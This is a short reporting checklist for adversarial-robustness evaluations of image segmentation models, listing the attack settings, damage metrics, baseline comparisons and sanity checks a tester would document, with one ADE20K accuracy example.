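- **Attack:** the loss, any pixel weights and whether the gradient flows through them, the starting point, step rule, iterations and restarts, and how the tester chose the final perturbation.
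- **Damage:** the score, its tolerance, the reference output, and which pixels count. Leaving out background pixels raised the clean accuracy of one of Croce and colleagues' ADE20K models from 75.5% to 80.2%.
- **Comparisons:** the clean score, the score under random noise of the same norm, and an undefended model under the same attack.
- **Checks:** the curves for more iterations and larger budgets, the result for each loss separately as well as the worst case, and any check that failed or that the tester skipped.
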